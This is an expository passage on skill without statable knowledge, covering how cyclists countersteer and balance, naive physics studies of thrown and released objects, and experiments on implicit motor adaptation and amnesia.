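To turn right, a rider first has to lean right, or she will topple to the left. The usual way to start the lean is to steer left for a moment. The wheels move out to the left, the rider begins to fall to the right, and she then steers right to hold the lean. Engineers call this countersteering. The swerve is easy to miss because it is small. In a computer simulation by Kooijman and colleagues of a turn at 5 metres per second, the front wheel moved only 2 centimetres away from the turn. In an activity for the Exploratorium, a science museum, Hipschman suggests riding through a puddle and then turning sharply, so that the wet track shows the swerve.

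The psychologist Doyle (1987), in *The Skill of Bicycle Riding*, asked ten regular cyclists how they begin a turn. Nine said that they turned the handlebars the way they wanted to go. The tenth said that he leaned that way without turning the bars. None of them mentioned first turning the bars the opposite way. The nine may have been right about some turns, because a rider can also begin a turn by letting a small fall continue instead of checking it, but the tyre marks Doyle inspected suggested that riders normally turn the bars the opposite way first. *It takes two neurons to ride a bicycle* describes a skilled rider who had to learn again on a simulated bicycle, and was surprised to find that he had to push the bars left to go right.

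Like the catchers who misdescribed their gaze, the cyclists were wrong about something easy to put into words. But Doyle asked only ten people, and the question was about turning rather than staying upright.

To measure how people stay upright, Doyle built a bicycle without gyroscopic or castor stability. An ordinary bicycle does some of the steering itself, so a recording of its handlebars mixes the rider's movements with the bicycle's own. He blindfolded his riders, who included his son, daughter and granddaughter, and recorded how the bicycle leaned and how the handlebars moved as they rode slowly in a straight line.

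Doyle's riders weaved from side to side, as they would if they followed a general procedure that works well enough in all ordinary conditions but always overshoots a little. In principle, a rider could instead work out exactly how fast to turn the bars for her bicycle, speed and lean, and stop each fall precisely where she wanted. The riders' handlebar movements mostly repeated, after a short delay, the speed at which the bicycle was rolling to one side. They also made occasional short pushes to adjust the angle of lean. When Doyle programmed a simulated rider to do the same, its ride was almost identical to the recordings.

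A rider can follow a procedure like this without knowing the radius of the curve or the square of the speed, but the rider's nervous system must register how fast the bicycle is tipping. The weaving never quite goes away with practice, although the University of Cambridge notes that it can be almost imperceptible in an expert.

Doyle ran out of time before he could record fast riding, and had only one usable record of a rider manoeuvring. Slow runs on an unmodified bicycle looked much the same as those on the modified one, because a bicycle steers itself very little at low speed. It remained unclear how the rider and the bicycle share the work of balancing at normal speeds. In 2011 Kooijman and colleagues still described exactly how people balance a bicycle as an open question.

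### Does the cyclist know the component acts?

Polanyi thought that a cyclist who can ride must also know how to perform the muscular acts that make up riding, though he cannot say what they are. It would be odd, he argued, to say that someone knows how to ride but not how to coordinate the movements involved. The rider is aware of these acts only through their combined result. Motion studies may later identify some of them, but Polanyi pointed out that the rider could already perform them.

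Elsewhere he made a stronger claim, quoted in *A Toolkit for Travelling Facts*, that a skilled person succeeds by observing rules without knowing them as rules. In the passage with the formula, he wrote that such knowledge is "ineffectual, unless known tacitly", which suggests that a successful cyclist does know it tacitly.

Gourlay (2005), in *Tacit knowledge*, a paper for management researchers, objects that Polanyi gave no evidence that riders follow his rule. Polanyi worked out, or looked up, a physicist's description of a bicycle in a turn and then credited the rider with knowing it. In Gourlay's view, calling the rule tacit only renames the problem. The label assumes that whatever people do must rest on knowledge, so if they cannot state the knowledge, it must be tacit.

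Gourlay also says that Polanyi was "completely wrong" about how cyclists balance, but this goes too far. His evidence is Doyle's finding about countersteering, which concerns how a turn begins. Polanyi's rule concerns a rider who is already leaning, and that rider is right to steer towards the lean. The physics is sound, but Polanyi had no reason to think that it guides riders, and Doyle's recordings point to a different and simpler procedure.

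The weaker claim, that cyclists know how to perform the component acts, survives this criticism better. Gourlay prefers theories in which movement emerges from the body and its surroundings together, without knowledge stored in the person. A bicycle that balances itself fits such theories, but Doyle's riders balanced on a machine that had lost its own stability, so the corrections came from them. If their nervous systems used the speed of the roll to steer, and the riders could not report doing so, their knowledge of how to do it was implicit. This will not convince someone who thinks that knowledge requires more, such as an inner statement of the rule.

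The sociologist Harry Collins, whose work Kiesling summarises in *New Work on Tacit Knowledge*, thinks Polanyi made the matter more mysterious than it is. Collins considers balancing a bodily ability that is not especially puzzling. He does find riding in traffic mysterious, because a cyclist has to know unspoken conventions that vary from place to place and belong to a community rather than to any one rider.

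### Drawing a bicycle

People are often just as vague about the machine itself. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described an "illusion of explanatory depth". They asked people to rate how well they understood things such as sewing machines, tides and rainbows, and found that the ratings fell after people tried to write out an explanation. Rozenblit and Keil suggested that the illusion is strongest for devices with visible parts, because people mistake seeing a mechanism for understanding it.

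These results rested on people's ratings of themselves, as Rebecca Lawson explained in an article for the cycling website road.cc. In *The science of cycology* (2006), Lawson tested what people knew. She gave them a sketch of a bicycle with parts missing and asked them to draw in the rest of the frame, the pedals and the chain. They then picked the correct frame, pedals and chain from sets of four pictures. She counted only mistakes that would stop a bicycle from working properly, such as a chain looped round both wheels, which would have to stretch whenever the rider steered.

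| Group | People | At least one drawing error | At least one wrong picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts, given no hint | 81 | 44% | 40% |
| Non-experts, told to think about how a bicycle works | 94 | 60% | 55% |
| Cycling experts, given no hint | 68 | 9% | 13% |

People did almost as badly with the pictures, so poor drawing cannot explain the errors. The hint did not help either. The second group did worse than the first, mainly because it contained more women, who made more errors than men in all three groups. When Lawson let 58 other non-experts look at a real bicycle during the test, only 16 per cent made a drawing error. One participant wrote afterwards, "I think I know less than I thought."

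In a sense, people ride bicycles without understanding them, as the study is sometimes taken to show. Among those in the three groups who rarely or never cycled, 97 per cent had learned to ride. But Lawson distinguishes knowledge of how the parts work together from the motor knowledge used in riding. A rider has to know that pushing the top pedal forward and down makes the bicycle go. She need not know that the chain turns the back wheel, and she can see and feel the machine while she uses it. The test did not cover balance, so even a perfect score would not show that a person knows how she stays upright.

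The overconfidence Rozenblit and Keil found was specific to explaining complicated mechanisms and natural phenomena. People were not overconfident in the same way about procedures such as baking a cake, which suggests that those who overrate their understanding of a device may still judge fairly well what they can do.

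## Everyday physics: good predictions in action, poor ones on paper

Many people who throw and catch well have false beliefs about how objects move. Psychologists call such beliefs naive or intuitive physics, and usually study them by asking students to draw the path of a moving object. They have also turned the same problems into physical tasks, to compare what people draw with what they do.

### The ball in the curved tube

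In *Curvilinear motion in the absence of external forces* (1980), McCloskey, Caramazza and Green showed 47 students diagrams of curved tubes, seen from above, and asked them to draw the path of a ball after it left the tube. One tube was bent into a C and another into a spiral. In a related problem, a ball is being whirled on a string when the string breaks.

Seen from above, the ball moves off in a straight line every time. Inside the tube, the wall keeps pushing it towards the inside of the curve, which makes it turn. At the exit the push stops, and the ball keeps the direction it had at that moment. A string pulls a whirling ball inwards in the same way until the string breaks.

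According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Naive physics*, a news report from the same year, 33 per cent of the students drew a curved path for the C-shaped tube, 51 per cent for the spiral and 30 per cent for the string. Fifteen of the students had never taken physics, 22 had taken it at high school and ten at college. Many of those who had taken a course still got the answer wrong.

Some students explained that the tube or the string gives the ball a curving "momentum" that eventually wears off. This resembles the medieval theory of impetus, which Scientific American's *Intuitive Physics* dates to the three centuries before Newton. According to that theory, an object set in motion acquires an impetus that keeps it moving until the impetus fades. In Newton's mechanics, a moving object keeps moving without a force, and a force is needed only to change its speed or direction.

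Physics teachers see a similar idea when they ask students about a coin rising after a toss. Many students draw an upward arrow on the coin, and in interviews they say it stands for the force of the throw. Apart from air resistance, the only force on the coin is its weight, which points down. Rachel Scherr and her colleagues, who describe this example, say impetus is perhaps the most cited student idea about forces in the literature. Some physics educators see answers like these as the beginnings of a sophisticated understanding of force and motion, not only as errors to correct.

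McCloskey (1983), in *Naive Theories of Motion*, took the impetus errors as evidence that people acquire a well-developed theory through experience. Cooke and Breedin (1994), in *Constructing naive theories of motion on the fly*, suggested instead that people put an explanation together when asked for one. When Kaiser, McCloskey and Proffitt (1986), in *Development of intuitive theories of motion*, gave the tube problem to children aged 4 to 12, preschoolers did as well as college students and school-age children did worse. This is also hard to reconcile with McCloskey's view, because a theory that simply built up with experience would not produce that pattern.

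### A ball in the air

People are also wrong about thrown balls, which are more familiar than balls in spiral tubes. Without air resistance, a ball thrown with horizontal and upward speeds of 10 metres per second each leaves the hand at 14.1 metres per second, slows to 10 at the top of its flight, and is back at 14.1 when it falls to the height of the hand.

Hecht and Bertamini (2000), in *Understanding Projectile Acceleration*, showed 176 students a sketch of one person throwing a ball to another and asked them to mark the point where the ball moved fastest. On average the marks fell near the middle of the path. The students then chose a description of how the ball's speed changes, and 47 per cent chose one in which the ball speeds up after leaving the hand. Of the 84 who saw a curved path, 32 per cent correctly said that the ball slows down and then speeds up, while 37 per cent said the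 reverse.

Hecht and Bertamini considered whether students had thought only about the ball's horizontal speed. If so, the students should have said that this speed stays constant or, allowing for air resistance, decreases. Only 9 per cent of all the students chose the first answer and 23 per cent the second. Impetus does not explain the mistake either, since a fading impetus can only slow a ball down. Hecht and Bertamini suggest that people project the thrower's intentions onto the ball.

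Gunners can shoot well with a wrong theory of flight. In 1577 Paulus Puchner taught the gunners of Saxony that a cannonball rises in a straight line along the direction of the barrel, then follows a circular arc, then drops vertically. The gunners first fired a cannon at 45 degrees to find its greatest range, which Puchner's theory could not tell them, and then used a geometrical construction to get the barrel angle for shorter distances. Hecht and Bertamini remark that the method was apparently accurate enough for the time.

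### Familiar problems and moving pictures

Kaiser, Jonides and Alexander (1986), in *Intuitive reasoning about abstract and familiar physics problems*, mounted a clear plastic spiral tube on a board and asked 80 students to predict the path a ball bearing would take when it rolled out, and the path water would take if somebody attached a hose to the tube. Both paths are straight, but 53 students were right about the water and only 31 about the ball.

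Solving the water problem first did not help much. Of the 26 students who got it right, 15 then solved the ball problem, compared with 10 of the 27 who saw the ball problem first. With so few people, this difference could easily be chance. A second experiment, with 81 women, added a problem about a bullet fired from a rifle with a curved barrel. Fifty-one got both the water and the bullet right, while 39 got the ball right.

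Their explanations suggest why the answer did not carry over. One student with top marks in two years of high-school physics said "bullets always go straight" and that water from a twisted garden hose does too, but she imagined the ball following the tube round. Others thought the bullet was too fast to pick up the curve, or that liquids and solids move differently. Kaiser and colleagues concluded that people first look for a similar event in memory and turn to general ideas about motion only when they find none. If so, people may answer the hose question correctly without using any physics.

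Seeing the motion helps in some cases. Smith, Battaglia and Vul (2018), in *Different Physical Intuitions Exist Between Tasks, Not Domains*, describe experiments from 1985 and 1992 in which people chose the correct path more often when they watched an animation of the whole event with the object moving at a natural, changing speed. Still pictures and constant-speed animations did not help. But when Hecht and Bertamini animated throws at shallow angles, viewers made the same mistake about speed as people had made on paper. Recognising that a motion looks natural is also different from recognising a true statement about it.

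### What a physics course changes

Kaiser and colleagues reported that physics training was associated with correct answers to the ball problem but not to the familiar problems. The counts from their second experiment do not fit that claim well. Of the 43 women who had taken physics, 32 (74%) solved both familiar problems, compared with 19 of the 38 (50%) who had not. The gap was smaller for the ball problem, with 24 of the 43 (56%) solving it compared with 15 of the 38 (39%). The women who had taken physics may have been better at such problems to begin with.

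Other studies differ on how much teaching helps. In 1981, Caramazza, McCloskey and Green found that people with formal instruction made fewer errors about the path of a ball cut loose from a pendulum. In 1985, Halloun and Hestenes tested college students on simple problems about force before and after a first-year physics course. The results were dismal both times, according to Davis, Marcus and colleagues (2021), in *Physics Engines as Cognitive Models of Intuitive Physical Reasoning*.

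Davis and colleagues also quote a Harvard physics student who, while taking a test devised by Hestenes, asked whether to answer according to what the course taught or "how I usually think about these things". For this student, at least, the course had added a second way of answering without replacing the first.

### Pushing, throwing and dropping

False beliefs about motion can affect people's actions as well as their answers on paper, at least in an unfamiliar task that leaves time to plan. In 1983, McCloskey and Kohl asked people to slide a puck through a curved section marked on a table without letting it cross the edges. Some moved the puck in an arc before letting go, apparently expecting it to keep curving.

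The developmental psychologists Krist, Fieberg and Wilkening found the opposite in 1993 with a more ordinary task. Children and adults pushed a ball off a raised platform so that it would land on a target on the floor. They also rated how fast the ball would have to go. A ball pushed horizontally from height h falls for √(2h/g) seconds, so to land a distance d away it needs a speed of

v = d√(g/2h)

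For a target 1 metre away, the required speed is 2.2 metres per second from a platform 1 metre high and 3.1 metres per second from one half as high, because the ball has less time to cover the distance. People of all ages pushed harder when the platform was lower or the target further away, as the formula requires. But in their ratings, many of the children and some of the adults ignored the height or got its effect the wrong way round, even though the speeds they produced were suitable.

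This kind of skill often needs practice at the task itself. Hecht and Bertamini describe experiments by Stimpel in 1933, in which people threw an ivory ball at a target 5 metres away. Their first throws were inefficient, but over several series of 317 throws each, their throwing angle came close to 45 degrees, which takes the least effort. In a later study by Krist and colleagues, children rode on a conveyor belt and tried to drop an object onto a target below. At first, all of them let go directly above the target, which is too late because the object keeps moving forward as it falls. They quickly learned to let go earlier.

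People also sometimes fail to use facts they know. Rebecca Lawson, the psychologist who asked people to draw bicycles, is a diver. Davis and colleagues retell her story of fetching weight belts for herself and two friends from a boat in a harbour. She put on her own belt, took the other two in her hands, slipped into the water and sank. She had carried lead belts for years and knew that her own was just heavy enough to offset the buoyancy of her suit. She saved herself by dropping her friends' belts.

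### A physics engine in the head

In 2013 Peter Battaglia, Jessica Hamrick and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed that people often predict physical events well because the mind contains an "intuitive physics engine", similar to the software that moves objects in a video game. As the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes it, the mind turns what a person sees into a model of objects in space, then advances the model step by step to predict what will happen. Psychologists call this mental simulation.

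The physics in such a model can be exactly right while the predictions are uncertain, because a person sees only roughly where things are. Suppose a block 10 centimetres wide overhangs the block beneath it, and will tip off if more than half its width, 5 centimetres, sticks out. A person looking at it judges the overhang to be about 4.5 centimetres, give or take half a centimetre. Each time she runs the simulation, she starts from a slightly different overhang near that estimate. If her errors follow a bell curve, the block stays put in about five runs out of six. She therefore says it will probably stay, although the real block's overhang already determines whether it will.

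Battaglia and colleagues showed people pictures of block towers and asked whether the towers would fall, and in which direction. In another task, people saw towers of red and green blocks on a table and judged whether more red or green blocks would fall off if something hit the table. Their answers were much like the predictions of a model that applied Newtonian mechanics to uncertain block positions. Researchers often call such models "noisy Newton" models.

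That same year, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis objected that people make gross errors about balance beams, which obey the same mechanics as towers, and that poor eyesight cannot account for these errors. They took this to mean that people understand some physical principles and not others. But most of the experiments that found errors had asked for drawings or explanations, while most of those that found accuracy had asked for a single judgement, such as where an object would end up. How well people did might therefore depend on the kind of question rather than the physics.

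### The cut pendulum

Smith and colleagues separated the two possibilities by keeping the physics the same and changing the task. A ball swings on a cord until the cord is cut. If the cord is cut at the end of a swing, where the ball is momentarily still, the ball drops straight down. If it is cut at the lowest point, where the ball is moving horizontally at its fastest, the ball flies forward in a curve. The simulated pendulum in their experiment swung out to 35 degrees and took 2.5 seconds to go there and back, so a real one would be about a metre and a half long. Its ball would move at about 2.3 metres per second at the bottom, and if released there it would travel about a metre forward while falling a metre.

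Thirty-five undergraduates took part, and the researchers dropped three who seemed to be answering at random. In the catching task, students saw where a knife would cut the cord and used the mouse to move a bucket to where they thought the ball would land. In the releasing task, the bucket stayed still and they clicked to cut the cord. Each student saw 48 situations five times in each task. Except in a practice trial, the screen hid the falling ball, so students could not watch its flight and adjust, as a fielder can. They learned only whether the ball had landed in the bucket, and the researchers found no sign that they improved. Finally, each student drew the ball's path on paper for four different cuts.

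The researchers compared the results with a noisy Newton model. The model applied the correct equations of flight, but it included uncertainty about how far behind the screen the pendulum hung and an error that grew as the ball fell. To compare the drawings with the bucket positions, they extended each drawn line and calculated where it would reach the height of the bucket.

| Task | Correlation with the noisy Newton model | Correlation with the exact answer | Correlation between people's errors and the model's errors |
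|---|---|---|---|
| Catching | 0.988 | 0.969 | 0.92 |
| Releasing | 0.998 | 0.989 | 0.93 |
| Drawing | 0.946 | 0.946 | −0.41 |

The last column is the most informative, because any sensible guess will correlate with the exact answer. A ball released further to the right usually lands further to the right. The students tended to put the bucket too near the middle of the screen when catching and to overshoot it when releasing, and so did the model. But in the drawings, people's errors tended to go in the opposite direction from the model's.

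Smith and colleagues also tested four rules that ignore or distort the physics. Under the first, the ball leaves in a straight line at an angle that depends on the angle of the cord. Under the second, it continues outwards along the line of the cord. Under the third, it drops straight down. Under the fourth, an impetus rule, it continues along the arc for a fixed distance and then falls. All four fitted people's catching and releasing much worse than the noisy Newton model did.

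The noisy Newton model best described how 24 of the 32 students placed the bucket and cut the cord. Only seven students drew paths that were roughly right, and only two drew all four correctly. Twelve of those 24 drew straight lines at an angle. None of the other eight drew the kind of path that best described their own catching and releasing. Nobody drew an impetus path, and only 11 per cent had done so in the 1981 study of the same problem. Impetus may therefore be a good account of what people say about tubes and strings, but it is a poor general account of naive physics.

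Students had seen a moving pendulum in the computer tasks but only a still diagram on paper. In a second experiment, 67 students drew the paths on a screen with the mouse, and about half of them first watched the pendulum swing. Those who had watched were more likely to realise that a ball cut loose at the lowest point keeps moving sideways. But they also tended to think that a ball released at the end of its swing keeps moving, although it is still for an instant at that point. Six per cent of them got that path right, compared with 24 per cent of those who had seen only a still picture. Watching did not make people more likely to draw the correct curve for any of the other three cuts.

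### One system or several

Smith and colleagues concluded that people use different systems of knowledge for different tasks. Placing a bucket requires an exact position, which a simulation can provide. Someone drawing a path may assume that the experimenter wants only the general direction, and work it out from a few verbal facts, such as that the ball is moving right and that gravity will pull it down. In the published abstract, which is slightly more cautious than an earlier draft, they write that the contrast in performance is not driven "solely" by one system of knowledge that is right about some principles and wrong about others.

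Smith and colleagues also considered a simpler explanation, that people draw from the same accurate simulation but read it off carelessly. A few imprecise points taken from a curve can look like a straight line. However, they note that people make the same kinds of error when they describe a motion in words without drawing it first. This is some evidence against carelessness, but each person made only four drawings, and nobody scored them for accuracy as the students drew. A fairer test would ask for drawings as precise as catching requires, and Smith and colleagues recommend something similar.

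The good performance also has more than one possible explanation. Davis and colleagues suggest that people may simply learn from experience where to put a bucket, as they learn to recognise a cat, without working through the ball's path. The pendulum study does not rule this out, because the four rival rules it tested were crude. Smith and colleagues claim only that people's answers match Newton's equations, and leave open how the mind reaches those answers. In the terms used earlier, the students' catching conformed to Newton's laws, but the experiment could not show whether anything in their minds represented those laws.

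Davis and colleagues argue that the pendulum result is a problem for the theory of mental simulation. If people use accurate physics to catch a ball released from a pendulum but not to draw its path, the theory makes no general predictions unless its proponents can specify in advance when people will use it. Davis and colleagues also list cases in which simulation seems useless. If a traveller's locked suitcase goes missing and turns up in the wrong city, she can be sure that the shirt she packed is still inside. She cannot simulate the journey because she doesn't know what happened, but the rule that things stay in closed containers is enough.

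Their strongest evidence is a kind of error that simulation should not allow. Someone who judges how likely an event is by counting the simulated runs in which it happens can never count more runs with both of two events than with one of them. Yet in experiments with colliding balls and towers of blocks, people sometimes judged two events together to be more likely than one of them alone. They also often failed to notice when one or two objects appeared in a scene or vanished from it, although a simulation has to keep track of every object.

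Researchers also disagree about which of a person's intuitions are accurate. Kozhevnikov and Hegarty argued in 2001 that people's automatic expectations follow impetus theory and that explicit knowledge can correct them, which is nearly the reverse of what the pendulum study found. Zago and Lacquaniti proposed in 2005 that people judge falling objects badly by eye but move accurately to intercept them. In one of their group's experiments, people who pressed a button when a falling ball passed a marker seemed to ignore its acceleration. Smith and colleagues did not measure timing, and their students moved a mouse instead of handling a ball, so their results provide little evidence about how well people catch real balls.

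Drawing on Hartshorne and Jing's 2025 review of research in education, developmental psychology and cognitive science, the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes two traditions. Education researchers study people's mistakes and mostly see teaching as finding wrong ideas and replacing them. Supporters of mental simulation study people's successes with such things as collisions, liquids and fabrics. According to the encyclopedia, there is still no strong consensus about which framework is right.

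Several recent proposals keep simulation but limit its role. Bass and colleagues argued in 2021 that people simulate only part of a scene to save time and memory, and that this produces some of the fallacies critics had cited against the theory. Others, including Smith and colleagues in 2023 and Sosa, Gershman and Ullman in 2025, combine simulation with quick rules. Someone glancing at a stack of blocks might use a rule of thumb such as "If it's tall, it'll fall", which is fast but sometimes wrong, and run a simulation only when they need a more exact answer.

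## How movements are learned without being put into words

A person who picks up a nearly empty milk carton, thinking it is full, jerks it into the air. Her arm starts to pull with the force a full carton needs before she can feel the mistake and correct it, because a voluntary response to an unexpected tug on the arm takes more than a tenth of a second. To move smoothly, she has to rely partly on prediction. Her predictions improve with practice, though she usually can't say what has changed.

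Movement scientists explain this with internal models, which are learned mappings in the nervous system between motor commands (the signals that make muscles contract) and their sensory results. *An Implicit Plan Overrides an Explicit Strategy during Visuomotor Adaptation* (Mazzoni and Krakauer, 2006) describes two kinds. An inverse model works from the movement a person wants to the commands that should produce it, and a forward model works from the commands to the movement they will probably cause. When a woman reaches for a cup, she only has to choose the cup consciously. The inverse model supplies commands for her arm, the forward model predicts where her hand will go, and her eyes and the sensors in her muscles register where it went. Any difference between the predicted and actual movement is a sensory prediction error, which changes the models slightly so that her next reach matches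 the prediction better.

### Learning a little from each error

Researchers study this process by creating errors. In a visuomotor rotation experiment, a person steers a cursor towards a target on a screen by moving her hand, which she cannot see. The computer then rotates the cursor's path, for example by 30 degrees counterclockwise around the starting point. If she reaches straight for the target, the cursor misses it by 30 degrees to the left. To hit it, she has to move her hand 30 degrees to the right of the target.

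A simple rule describes how the direction of her hand changes from one reach to the next:

x(n+1) = a·x(n) + b·e(n)

Here x(n) is the number of degrees her hand has shifted to counter the rotation on reach n, and e(n) is the error on that reach. Retention, a, is the share of the shift that remains on the next reach, and error sensitivity, b, is the share of the error she corrects each time. On the first reach her hand has not shifted and the error is 30 degrees. If a is 0.99 and b is 0.1, the shift on the second reach is 0.1 × 30 = 3 degrees. The second error is therefore 27 degrees, and the shift on the third reach is 0.99 × 3 + 0.1 × 27 ≈ 5.7 degrees.

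| Reaches completed | Shift of the hand | Error on the next reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 30° |
| 1 | 3.0° | 27.0° |
| 2 | 5.7° | 24.3° |
| 5 | 12.0° | 18.0° |
| 10 | 18.8° | 11.2° |
| 20 | 24.6° | 5.4° |
| 40 | 27.0° | 3.0° |

The shift levels off at 27.3 degrees. At that point she loses 1 per cent of it between reaches and regains 10 per cent of the remaining error of 2.7 degrees, and both amounts are 0.27 degrees. For a rotation of r degrees, the shift levels off at br/(1 − a + b).

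If the computer now switches the rotation off, her hand will still veer about 27 degrees to the right, and the cursor will miss on that side. Researchers treat this error, called an aftereffect, as a sign that the learning was implicit, because someone who had been aiming to the right on purpose could stop at once.

### Telling people the trick

Mazzoni and Krakauer tested what happens when a conscious strategy competes with this process. Eighteen people, in two groups, sat with one hand taped into a fist and pointed with the wrist at eight targets spaced 45 degrees apart in a circle. After some normal practice, the cursor began to veer 45 degrees counterclockwise. Once people in one group had missed badly twice, the researchers explained the problem and told them to aim at the next target clockwise, so that the rotation would carry the cursor to the right one.

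Aiming at the neighbouring target worked immediately, and the errors fell to nearly zero. But as the group went on, the cursor drifted away from the target they were trying to hit and towards the one they were aiming at. In interviews afterwards, everyone said they had been frustrated that they kept getting worse. None of them realised that they had been adapting to the rotation around the neighbouring target.

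The rule can account for the drift if the error is the distance between where the cursor goes and where the forward model predicts it will go. The model predicts that the cursor will go where the person aims. When the strategy works perfectly, the cursor lands on the correct target, 45 degrees from where the model predicted. The hand therefore shifts clockwise, as it would without a strategy, even though the cursor already reaches the target. After a shift of 10 degrees, the cursor lands 10 degrees clockwise of the target.

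Over the first 24 reaches, the group with the strategy adapted about as fast as the group without one, with no statistically reliable difference. With so few people, the researchers could easily have missed a modest difference, and the group without a strategy did end up adapting more. The average aftereffects were similar, at 14 and 17 degrees. People who aimed at the neighbouring target without any rotation had no aftereffect when they went back to normal aiming.

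In a longer experiment, reported in *Flexible Cognitive Strategies during Motor Learning*, Taylor and Ivry (2011) found that the drift reversed after about a hundred reaches and participants hit the target again. The participants had apparently changed their aiming strategy to compensate for an adaptation they did not know about.

### Separating aim from adaptation

Taylor, Krakauer and Ivry (2014), in *Explicit and Implicit Contributions to Learning in a Sensorimotor Adaptation Task*, tracked both kinds of learning from reach to reach. Sixty young adults each made 320 reaches with a cursor that, without their being told, moved at a 45-degree angle to their hand. For half of them, the screen showed a ring of 63 numbered marks around the target, and before each reach they said which number they would aim at to make the cursor hit the target. The researchers subtracted the direction of this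 aim from the hand's actual direction and took the difference as implicit learning.

People changed their aim on about 60 per cent of reaches at first and about 40 per cent towards the end, and were more likely to change it after a miss. The implicit part grew slowly and smoothly. By the last eight reaches it was 34 degrees for people who saw the cursor throughout each reach, and 26 degrees for people who saw only where it ended up. If their hands had compensated fully for the rotation, deliberate aiming would have supplied the other 11 and 19 degrees respectively.

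The researchers then removed the cursor and the marks, and told everyone to aim straight at the target. The hands of those who had been reporting their aim still veered by 26 and 22 degrees respectively. The hands of those who had never reported an aim veered by 32 and 22 degrees. Both figures are well short of 45 degrees, so these people too had probably been aiming off target, even though nobody had suggested it. Earlier experiments had often switched the rotation off without warning, so some of the aftereffect that researchers attributed to implicit learning may have come from a strategy that people had not yet given up.

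The subtraction assumes that implicit and explicit learning add up to the whole. ’t Hart, Taqvi and colleagues (2024) tested that assumption in several ways in *Measures of Implicit and Explicit Adaptation Do Not Linearly Add* and rejected it, so the exact size of each part is uncertain. There was an early sign of this in Taylor and colleagues' own data, where a person's implicit learning, calculated by subtraction, was only weakly related to her aftereffect (a correlation of 0.36). But the aftereffect does not depend on subtraction, and it was large in all four groups.

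### Where implicit adaptation departs from the rule

Under the rule, with the values above, the plateau is always 91 per cent of the rotation, so a 60-degree rotation should produce a shift of about 55 degrees. But *Fundamental processes in sensorimotor learning* (Tsay, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reports that implicit learning is about the same size over a wide range of rotations, and that typical aftereffects of a 45-degree rotation are 15 to 25 degrees. A lower error sensitivity would make the rule fit any one of these rotations, but it would then fail for the others.

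More practice does not close the gap. In *Implicit Visuomotor Adaptation Remains Limited after Several Days of Training*, Wilterson and Taylor (2021) trained people on five consecutive days, and implicit adaptation still levelled off. When people meet the same rotation a second time, their strategies work better but their implicit learning is weaker. A rule with fixed values of a and b instead predicts the same learning each time.

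Whether the cursor hits the target also affects implicit learning, although the rule has no term for it. In *The influence of task outcome on implicit motor learning*, Kim, Parvin and Ivry (2019) kept the cursor's rotation the same and changed only the size of the target. Implicit learning was much weaker when the target was big enough for the cursor to hit.

Researchers disagree about the speed of implicit learning. With the values above, the rule takes about 20 reaches to get nine-tenths of the way to its plateau, and Taylor and colleagues also measured slow implicit learning. But Ruttle, ’t Hart and Henriques measured aftereffects after every training reach in *Implicit motor learning within three trials* (2021) and found them close to their maximum after one to three reaches.

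One proposed explanation for the ceiling is that vision can shift the felt position of the hand only so far. Seeing a rotated cursor makes people feel that their hand is closer to the cursor than it is. According to *Understanding implicit sensorimotor adaptation as a process of proprioceptive re-alignment*, adaptation moves the hand until it feels as if it is at the target. Once the felt position has shifted as far as it can, a larger rotation would not produce more adaptation. On this account too, the person just feels that she is reaching straight ahead.

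### Corrections that people do not notice

People can also correct a movement while making it and then misjudge what they did. In 1998 Pierre Fourneret and Marc Jeannerod asked volunteers to draw a line straight ahead to a target on a tablet. A mirror hid the hand and showed only the line. On some trials, the computer tilted the line to the left or right by up to 10 degrees, and people compensated well by steering the hand the other way. Afterwards they indicated on a chart of lines which way their hand had gone. They greatly underestimated how far it had veered and tended to choose directions close to the line they had seen. A second group, who showed the direction by repeating the movement with their eyes closed, made similar mistakes.

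Lack of vocabulary cannot explain this, since people only had to pick a direction or move the hand again. But when Slachevsky and colleagues increased the tilt step by step in 2001, healthy people noticed something was wrong at about 14 degrees on average.

### Learning without remembering

The best-known evidence for skill without statable knowledge comes from Henry Molaison, whom researchers called H.M. In 1953 a surgeon treated his severe epilepsy by removing both hippocampi, which are deep brain structures important for memory, and much of the surrounding tissue. Molaison could remember almost nothing that happened to him after the surgery. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace the outline of a star while he watched his hand only in a mirror. Over 39 attempts on three days he became faster and made fewer errors, although each day he had no memory of having seen the task before.

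Amnesia may impair the learning of some motor skills, although textbooks often conclude that it spares them. De Brigard (2019), in *Know-how, intellectualism, and memory systems*, went back to the original reports and found mixed results. H.M., who had amnesia, matched healthy people at tapping out a sequence with a stylus. When he had to keep a stylus on a moving target, he improved but levelled off at about half their performance. He never learned to find the path through a grid of metal bolts by touching one bolt at a time. Healthy people needed about 17 attempts on average, but testing stopped after H.M. had made 215 attempts and 2,877 errors. The path is arguably closer to a fact than to a skill, since one person could simply tell it to another, so this failure is weak evidence about motor learning. His result on the moving target is stronger evidence that amnesia can impair it.

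*Procedural Learning and Memory Rehabilitation in Korsakoff's Syndrome* describes an early study in which nine people with amnesia caused by Korsakoff's syndrome, a brain disorder usually linked to heavy drinking, learned to follow a moving target as well as nine healthy people did. *The Remains of the Day in Dissociative Amnesia* reports a comparison of ten amnesic patients with 25 healthy people, in which the patients' ability to learn skills resembling everyday activities was also preserved.

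*Revisiting the Role of the Medial Temporal Lobe in Motor Learning* (McDougle, Wilterson and colleagues, 2022) describes tests of L.S.J., a woman in her sixties who had lost nearly all of both hippocampi. At first, with a plain cursor and target, she could not keep the goal of the task in mind. She had been a keen amateur pilot, so the researchers turned the cursor into an aeroplane and the target into a runway, and she could then remember the goal. She improved with practice, for instance over three days of reaching with left and right reversed, but she tended to do worse than healthy people of her age. She did not learn at all in another task, which involved flying a helicopter across a five-by-five grid using keys that moved it in unexpected directions.

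Different parts of adaptation may also depend on different kinds of memory. Some researchers model adaptation with two copies of the update rule, one that learns a lot from each error but forgets quickly, and one that learns and forgets slowly. *Early-Stage Alzheimer's Disease Affects Fast But Not Slow Adaptive Processes* reports a test of this model in patients who reached while a machine pushed their hand off course. The patients' fast process retained less than that of healthy people, but their slow process retained as much.

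### What the instructions supply

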